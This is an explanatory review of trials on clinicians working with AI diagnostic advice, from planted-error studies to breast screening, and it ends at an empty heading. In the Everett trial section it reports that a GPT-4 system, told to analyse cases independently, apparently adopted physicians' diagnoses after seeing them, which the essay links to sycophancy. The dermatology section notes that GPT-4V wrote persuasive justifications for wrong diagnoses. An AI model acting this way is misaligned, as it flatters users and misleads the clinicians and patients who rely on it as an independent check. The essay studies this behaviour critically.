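It would be easy to read the result as "AI errors make doctors 14 points worse". But the control group had correct advice, and the trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT. The difference between the groups therefore has two parts:

difference = (score with correct advice − score without advice) + (score without advice − score with flawed advice)

The first part is help that the doctors missed, and the second is harm. Suppose the same doctors would have scored 78% unaided. Based on the raw scores, correct advice would then have raised their scores by about 7 points, and flawed advice would have lowered them by about 5. If they would have scored only 72% unaided, even advice that was wrong half the time left them slightly better off than no advice. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities.

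Measuring how an LLM affects physicians' decisions requires a comparison group without one. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) compared physicians who had an LLM with physicians who had only conventional resources. The trial studied ordinary LLM advice, so it measured whether that advice helped, but not how much harm planted errors would do.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), an earlier JAMA study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, did measure harm against a baseline, though with a different kind of AI. Hospital clinicians read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They judged two of the vignettes without AI, which provided the baseline (HealthDay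 News, 2023). Predictions from a standard AI model, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately and systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Clinicians would therefore have done better without the biased predictions, a conclusion the Lahore trial can't support.

### Automation bias or false information

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Shimizu have objected that the effect in the Lahore trial resembles the ordinary influence of false information. Doctors also tend to do worse when a referral letter gives the wrong diagnosis or a laboratory report belongs to another patient, and few people would call that automation bias. The trial also cannot show whether the doctors failed to scrutinise the advice, because it measured their answers but not how they reached them. A doctor who checked the recommendation carefully and found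 it convincing could get the same score as one who simply copied it.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the same flawed text to two groups, telling one that ChatGPT wrote it and the other that an experienced colleague did. Two more groups would receive a correct text with the same two labels, and a fifth would work without advice. The part of the effect that comes from automation would then be

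automation effect = loss from errors labelled as AI − loss from errors labelled as a colleague's

If the result were close to zero, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right that the doctors were reacting to false information in general. It would also help to record how long each doctor spends on the advice, which reference sources they open and whether they look at the patient's details again. If the AI label makes doctors check less, that is automation bias in the strict sense, even if some still reach the right answer.

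Such a trial would have to be much larger. With 44 doctors, the confidence interval for the loss extended about 6 points on either side. Comparing two such losses would take 88 doctors and give an interval of about 8 points on either side, so an automation effect of 5 points could easily go undetected. Narrowing the interval to 4 points on either side would take roughly 360 doctors, plus the group without advice.

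A hospital's choice of remedy should depend on why doctors follow wrong advice. If they trust a computer more than they would trust a colleague, reminding them that it makes mistakes may help. If plausible but false text misleads them whatever its source, a reminder about AI addresses only part of the problem, and the hospital may gain more from better advice or from evidence that doesn't depend on the advice.

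### Training as a safeguard

All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Because there was no untrained group, we can't tell whether the training prevented a larger loss or had no effect. Only a trial that randomly assigned doctors to the course could settle this.

General courses will probably bring only modest gains. They can teach a doctor that LLMs make mistakes, but when treating a patient she needs to know whether a particular recommendation is wrong. That takes knowledge of the disease and time to check, and a doctor with six cases to complete in 75 minutes has about 12 minutes for each.

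Practice on realistic cases may work better than lectures, although the evidence is still limited. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI and then worked with a chatbot in a web application. It also notes that there is little research on automation bias at this stage of medical training.

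### A warning light for doubtful advice

Qazi and colleagues next tried warning doctors about individual recommendations, and posted the results in a June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The treatment and control groups had the same cases and recommendations, and the only planned difference was that the treatment group also saw two warnings.

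One was a reminder at the top of the screen of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets. It was the same for every case. The other was a traffic light for the individual recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average of the three determined the colour:

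- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant 100%, which requires all three models to be completely confident.

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and turn the light red. Green should be rare under this rule, so most of the useful information comes from whether the light is red or orange.

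The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the true benefit could be very small. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and compared different things, so this result doesn't show that the warnings recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial. Because the two warnings always appeared together, the trial also can't show whether the reminder or the traffic light was responsible.

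The 7.6-point gain is an average over correct and incorrect advice, so it doesn't show whether the warnings would help in a hospital where most advice is correct. Suppose the warnings raised scores by 20 points on the flawed cases, but also made doctors doubt good advice and lowered their scores by 5 points on the others. With three cases of each kind, the average gain would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the trial found. In a hospital where only one recommendation in ten is wrong, the same warnings would lower the average score by 2.5 points. The trial's result also fits a gain of about 15 points on the flawed cases and no change on the others, in which case the warnings would raise the hospital's average by about 1.5 points.

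A hospital could use the traffic light for real patients, because the three models rate the recommendation without access to the right answer. But the ratings might be less useful there than in the trial, where people had put the errors into the advice. An LLM may well detect a flaw that it would never have produced itself. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, it may rate the reasoning behind it as sound, and perhaps the other two models would too, since LLMs tend to make similar errors. The light would then stay orange, or even turn green, on the shared errors where a doctor most needs a warning.

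False alarms would also be more common. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of correct ones. When half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red lights mark a wrong recommendation. When one in ten is wrong, only 31% do, and doctors may learn to ignore the light, as hospital staff do with sepsis alerts. A hospital would need to test the light on errors that the LLM makes by itself, at their usual rate.

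### Whether explanations help

Another common proposal is for the AI to explain its answer so that the doctor can check the reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in their 2023 study. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations based on the patient's images and 231 did not. The biased models' explanations showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet the explanations did not help clinicians recover from the drop in accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

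A written explanation from an LLM might be easier to check than a highlighted image, but it might also be more persuasive. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) tested this on skin conditions. The study randomly assigned participants to one of four formats: the AI's diagnosis and confidence alone, a heat map of the relevant areas, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. A separate image model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V only wrote a justification for it, even when it was wrong.

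In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, but the gains and losses depended on the format.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
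|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was right five times out of six, this produced the highest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the diagnosis alone. On these figures, the explanation would do more harm than good only if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. However, the average gives every mistake the same weight, and a missed melanoma is far more serious than an unnecessary appointment. The explanation also helped by persuading people to follow the AI, when it would be better to help them check its diagnosis.

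In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses, in their own words, from photographs of many different skin conditions. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's diagnosis alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference between the two formats is not statistically significant.

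When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resist bad advice because they check it against what they already know. This may be true, but it is difficult to tell, because doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. They may do even worse on the difficult photographs that also mislead the AI. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, yet her accuracy stays the same. In the Lahore trial, by contrast, the doctors' accuracy started high enough to fall substantially.

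Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difference in difficulty by giving 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. The students were more likely than the physicians to be "deferential", which the researchers define as being right only in cases where the AI was right. But someone who ignores the AI and doesn't know the answer to the two or three cases it gets wrong also fits that definition. The comparison therefore supports the idea that expertise protects doctors, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between the groups is due to deference and how much to lack of knowledge.

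The explanations had a clearer benefit for physicians' confidence, which matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI. This could be useful in a clinic, where a doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient or take a biopsy. For lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but neither increase shows that they caught more mistakes.

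The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026). The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases with scans. One group worked without an LLM, and three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes unchanged, so the errors in the advice are ones that an LLM actually makes.

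| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no LLM | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (top diagnosis) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain is statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists spotting errors more easily when they can follow the reasoning. That explanation fits the comparison with the ranked list. But radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They outperformed that group partly because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its advice more accurate.

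The step-by-step group still did better when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The step-by-step advice was wrong in only four cases, so the 30% figure is uncertain. The study gives hospitals a reason to prefer step-by-step explanations to ranked lists, but little evidence that the explanations reveal the LLM's mistakes.

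The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors use such lists themselves to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 put the wrong diagnosis first in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the correct one was further down the list.

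## Whether the doctor or the AI should answer first

In the trials with planted errors, doctors could usually read the AI's advice before deciding on their own answer. A hospital could instead have the AI respond only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. That should protect her first judgment from the AI's mistakes, but her mistakes can then influence the AI.

### The same cases in two orders

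Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026). Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, spent an hour on up to six vignettes based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised only with written instructions.

The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each vignette into the system and received five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before giving their own answers. The 43 in the AI-second group first wrote down their answers, using conventional references such as UpToDate and Google. They then pasted in the vignette and their answers, read the AI's response, and had to either revise or keep their answers.

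In both groups the AI could also produce a synthesis of the two opinions in a table. The table listed every candidate diagnosis, whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and a short critique of the evidence for and against it. The AI-second group was supposed to see the synthesis immediately, although the AI left it out in 10% of their cases. It was optional for the AI-first group. Physicians could then question the AI before submitting their final answers.

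| | Cases scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional references only | 146 | 75% |
| AI second | 146 | 82% |
| AI first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

Both orders led to higher scores than conventional references. The 3-point difference between them could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. However, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

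This doesn't show that AI-first is the safer order. As in the melanoma experiment, people who follow a mostly accurate AI more closely tend to score higher on average, whether or not they check it. Everett and colleagues don't report separate scores for the cases the AI got wrong, where relying on it would do harm. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a forum post of an abstract covering 52 clinical studies, reports a similar result with the same difficulty: clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI output together than when they judged first.

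The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, so the group's 7-point gain compares the same people before and after. Some of these doctors might have improved just by looking at the case again, and the trial had no group that took a second look without AI.

Still, having the doctor answer first leaves a record of what the AI changed. In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physician read the AI's response. Nobody can make the same count for the AI-first group, because those physicians never recorded an unaided opinion.

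### When the AI has seen the doctor's answer

The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. A researcher running the sessions noticed that it didn't seem to be doing so. After the trial, the researchers therefore checked a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group, to see how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses.

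When the AI answered second, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first and could not have seen them. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the AI answered second and 24% when it answered first. Some overlap is natural because a competent physician and a competent AI should often think of the same diseases. The AI-first cases show roughly how much overlap to expect when the physician's answer cannot influence the AI.

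The sample is small and covers only two of the six vignettes. It compares 14 of 29 cases with 1 of 29 (95% confidence intervals of about 31% to 66% and 1% to 17%). The difference is too large to be due to sampling chance, but it could be much larger or smaller on other vignettes. The AI listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the physician's and still add two. The analysis doesn't show how often the AI dropped a correct diagnosis to make room for a wrong one.

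Everett and colleagues link the overlap to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. Developers train LLMs partly on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

An AI that moves towards the physician's opinion is a weaker check because it is less likely to contradict her when she is wrong. The hypothetical 1,000-case example from Amoei and colleagues can show how much this matters. Suppose the AI sees the physician's answer and adopts it in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

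| | Model judges separately | Model adopts half of the clinician's differing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 75 | 85 |
| Shared errors | 15 | 55 |
| Cases in which the two agree | 860 | 930 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| Wrong decisions by a clinician who accepts 80% of corrections and 20% of errors | 43 | 69 |

The model no longer contradicts the clinician in 40 of the 80 cases where it would have been right and she was wrong. Its accuracy falls only from 92.5% to 91.5%, because it also avoids 30 of its own mistakes. Agreement becomes more common but less informative, and a clinician who is good at judging advice has fewer chances to do so. She may even become more confident, since the AI now agrees with her 93% of the time.

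Instructing the model to ignore the clinician's answer evidently didn't work in this trial. Withholding the answer would be more reliable. The software could send the vignette alone, store the model's reply, and only then send both opinions for the synthesis. The physician might notice a short delay but no other difference.

### Pooling separate answers

If the physician and the AI both answer before seeing the other's opinion, neither can influence the other, and a formula can combine their answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), using 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on written cases. They had 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians and asked five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most probable diagnoses in each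 case.

Pooling free-text diagnoses is awkward because people use different names for the same disease. The researchers first matched every answer to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. A diagnosis then received points from everyone who had listed it:

points from one source = weight of the source × 1 / rank on its list

The diagnosis with the most points ranked first in the pooled list. The researchers set the weights using performance on one fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest. Each LLM had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed too few cases for an individual weight.

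Suppose a physician's list, which has a weight of 1, puts pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) first and acid reflux second. An LLM's list, which has a weight of 1.2, puts a heart attack first and pericarditis second. Pericarditis gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points, the heart attack 1.2 and reflux 0.5. Pericarditis comes first, even though the LLM's list has the greater weight and ranked another diagnosis first.

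Pooling one doctor with one AI can beat the better of the two because each lists a second choice as well as a first. If each gave only one answer, the party with the greater weight would win every disagreement, so the pooled answer would always match that party's. For the same reason, the method doesn't transfer directly to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, unless both parties also state how confident they are.

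Adding one physician's list improved the accuracy of every LLM, although four of the five were better than the average physician. Groups of physicians gained more from adding one of the two best LLMs than from adding another physician. Adding people helped the best LLM least, so it may well help today's stronger models even less.

Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and LLMs making different kinds of errors. Depending on the LLM, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician supplied it in 30% to 38% of those. When a physician and an LLM both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two LLMs that were both wrong. Wrong diagnoses therefore tended to split the points between them, while the correct diagnosis accumulated points.

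The errors were still not independent, because the cases that were hard for LLMs tended to be hard for physicians too. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases but, based on the same figures, in 62% to 70% of the cases that an LLM had missed.

The benefit would probably be smaller in a real clinic. Zöller and colleagues regard the gain they found as an upper limit because the platform's editors may prefer instructive cases to very common ones. Physicians could also enter a single diagnosis, while the LLMs always gave five, which makes the physicians' lists look less complete. Several of the researchers worked for the Human Diagnosis Project, so they had some interest in its method doing well.

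No physician in the study had to act on a pooled list. A doctor who receives one as advice may follow it uncritically, as she might any other advice. Zöller and colleagues mention an alternative in which a second physician joins only if the first disagrees with the LLMs or is unsure. That would save time on easy cases, but it would miss errors when the first physician and the LLMs agreed on the same wrong diagnosis.

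### A background check in Kenyan clinics

Neither study involved a patient in the room. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied an LLM tool used in ordinary visits at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, and a random half of the clinicians had access to the tool. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

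AI Consult sent the notes to GPT-4o each time a clinician finished a part of the record, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the prescription. The reply appeared as a colour:

- Green was a tick that required no action.
- Yellow was a bell that the clinician could open or ignore.
- Red was a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though she could still keep her decision.

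Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of its AI check right. It originally considered running the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it uncomfortable to take it back. An earlier version that clinicians had to open themselves reached only about 60% of visits.

At first, the pop-ups changed little. The last check in at least one category was still red in 35% to 40% of visits, and the rate was about the same for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then fixed technical problems, appointed respected colleagues as coaches, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests they were learning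 from it.

A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had used AI Consult, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. After the first month, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool, occurring in roughly 29% of visits compared with 35% without it. Treatment errors were 13% less common, at roughly 49% compared with 57%. Neither type of error was significantly less common with the tool during the first month, before the coaching.

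The raters worked from the clinicians' notes, and the tool encouraged longer notes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better documentation of the same care, although the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions. The result is also uncertain because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

When AI Consult's final check on the diagnosis was green, the raters still found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits, compared with 46% when it was red. For treatment errors, the figures were 34% and 68%. If the raters were right, the errors in visits marked green were shared by the clinician and AI Consult. AI Consult could work only with what the clinician had written down, so a symptom she never asked about was usually unavailable to both.

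Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that is not statistically significant. Only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. Staff reported one death in each group, and in both cases AI Consult had produced red alerts that might have helped. One clinician was in the group that couldn't see alerts. The other treated an infant with low oxygen during the first month, when the pop-ups didn't appear reliably, and it is unclear whether that clinician saw the alerts.

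OpenAI makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and the company selected the physicians who rated the visits. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit what a funder could influence, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome. It presents the 16% and 13% reductions on its website as evidence for the tool.

### The later trial at Penda

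A second trial looked mainly at patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, June 2026) followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The lead researchers came from outside Penda and OpenAI, though three authors worked for Penda.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others. Because failures were so rare, even a trial of almost 10,000 patients could easily miss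 a modest benefit.

Experts again rated both the diagnoses and the treatment plans in the records more highly when clinicians had the tool. But the trial found no improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a press release from a research centre involved in the trial, leads with the better ratings, although the trial mainly tested whether the tool reduced treatment failures.

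The most informative result for human oversight comes from an expert panel's review of 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved advice that the panel considered sound, because it rated only 82 of the 1,000 alerts neutral or worse. The clinicians may sometimes have known something about the patient that the record didn't contain, but on this evidence under-reliance was a much bigger problem at Penda than automation bias.

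When an alert works, it may be because the clinician goes back to the patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the sound on any other day. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. An LLM that reads notes can't hear a heart, so in such a case it helps by prompting the clinician to look for new evidence.

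### Whether the team beats the better partner

A study has to measure the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together to show whether the team beats its better member. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed the research on clinicians and LLMs and found that, in studies with all three measurements, the team did not consistently beat the AI alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Collaboration improved the quality of documentation, but about 26% to 36% of the output still contained factual errors.

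In studies of "collaboration", however, the AI may answer first or second, respond only when asked, or check notes in the background, and an average over such studies can hide the effect of each arrangement. In three studies, for example, working with an LLM took 0.4 minutes longer on average, but the confidence interval runs from about four minutes shorter to five minutes longer. Wang and colleagues estimate that 70% of the variation between these studies reflects real differences rather than chance, so a clinic can learn little from the average about how long its own version would take.

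The same problem can affect accuracy. The 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues used the same vignettes and scoring method as Everett and colleagues, and physicians without AI scored almost the same in both. In the Goh trial, physicians given an ordinary chatbot did not improve significantly and did worse than the LLM alone. In the Everett trial, which used a fixed order of answering and a synthesis, physicians gained 7 to 10 points and came close to the AI's own score. Averaging the two results would suggest that using an LLM has a small benefit, which describes neither trial well. The workflow may not explain the whole difference, because 32% of physicians in the Goh trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the Everett trial.

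## AI as a reader in breast cancer screening

Breast screening programmes combined two readers' opinions on the same image long before AI, so they already have rules about who reads first, who sees whose answer and who settles disagreements. They also have cancer registries, which let researchers count the cancers that every reader missed.

### Double reading and interval cancers

In double reading, two specialists, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Each decides whether to recall her for more images and possibly a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer. If the readers disagree or a case is difficult, a third reader or a small group decides, a step called arbitration or consensus.

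A second reader finds few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading also takes up a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries have too few radiologists. The second opinion is not always independent, either. In Skåne, the Swedish region where Lång and colleagues work, the second radiologist can see what the first one decided.

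An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Some grow after the screening, and dense breast tissue hides others. According to Lång and colleagues, about 20% to 30% showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. The interval cancer rate therefore includes the cancers that both readers overlooked and many that no reader could have found.

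### Where AI can enter

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review from 2026, describes three main ways of adding AI to double reading:

- The AI replaces one of the two readers, and arbitrators settle its disagreements with the other.
- The AI sorts mammograms by risk, and the risk determines how many people read them.
- The AI marks suspicious areas, and the radiologists make all the decisions.

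A programme can also keep both radiologists and add the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and a high AI score sent a case to the consensus discussion even if neither of them had selected it. This design protects the radiologists' judgment from the AI's mistakes, but both still have to read every case.

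*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated five arrangements using past mammograms. Automation bias improved results with a single reader but worsened them with several readers. This is probably because one reader who relies on an accurate AI gains some of its accuracy, while two readers who both rely on it start to make the same mistakes.

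### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to have reported results by early 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or reading with AI.

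The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the AI group, 7.2% of women had a score of 10, so about 92% had one human reader instead of two.

The radiologists knew the score when they began reading. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to look at the images first and switch the marks on at the end. They were to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was obviously false. As in ordinary double reading, they could refer a difficult case to two colleagues for a joint decision.

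Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The numbers of interval cancers in the table are calculated from the published rates.

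| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer (false positives) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
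| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The radiologists rejected many of the AI's warnings, recalling women after only 38.9% of the 655 examinations in the highest risk category.

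Interval cancers are the most direct evidence on shared errors, because counting cancers found at screening does not show how many the radiologist and the AI both missed. If the AI missed the same cancers as the one remaining radiologist, and a second radiologist would have caught them, interval cancers should have been more common in the AI group. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

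Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers, so many of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. If screening had found only 11 more cancers in the AI group, matching the fall in interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to about 77%. Finding a cancer a round earlier can still help the woman, even when it doesn't prevent an interval cancer.

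An interval cancer in the AI group is also not necessarily a shared error, because the AI may have given a high score that the radiologists dismissed. The overall rate doesn't distinguish these cases from those the AI scored as low risk. AuntMinnie describes plans to review the trial's interval cancers and run the AI on the control group's mammograms, which could help distinguish the two kinds of case.

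All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. A programme with newer staff might get different results, especially where a single person reads most of the mammograms.

### Whether AI misses the same cancers as radiologists

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, examined the overlap more directly. For cancers from a programme with double reading, a panel of radiologists reviewed the women's earlier mammograms to identify cancers that both readers had missed. Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that the readers had found. The models were about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer that both readers had missed as one that the readers had found.

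Jiang and colleagues also compared the areas that influenced the models with the outlines that two radiologists had drawn around each lesion. When the radiologists disagreed about a lesion's location, the models were less sensitive and the areas that influenced them matched the outlines less well. This suggests that lesions that are hard for radiologists to locate are also hard for AI.

The AI could still replace the second reader. A second radiologist would also find the cancers the first one missed harder to detect than average, so the AI only has to catch more of them than that radiologist would. But its accuracy on all cancers, the figure buyers usually see, overstates how well it would catch those the first reader missed. The 83% and 80% may also be too high, because the panel could count only cancers that were visible in hindsight.

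More recent evidence suggests that a better AI system doesn't necessarily correct more of the radiologists' mistakes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, published in 2026, compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers with the highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The upgrade made the AI better at recognising cancers that radiologists already find, as expected from Amin and colleagues' model of overlapping evidence. But many interval cancers are invisible at screening, so there may have been little room for improvement.

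Google's AI system has shown more promise on cancers that two human readers missed. Google and several National Health Service (NHS) organisations tested it on past mammograms from about 116,000 women in the UK. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), written by two Google employees, reports that the system detected 25% of the interval cancers that the original double reading had missed.

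*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the research paper on the same test, estimates that replacing one reader with the AI before arbitration would have raised cancer detection by 18% to 20%. But the human and AI together missed 40 cancers that two human readers had found, 35 of which the researchers classed as high risk. A programme that made this change would probably find more cancers overall, but it would give a clear result to some women whose cancer two human readers would have found.

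### Wrong AI ratings in the laboratory

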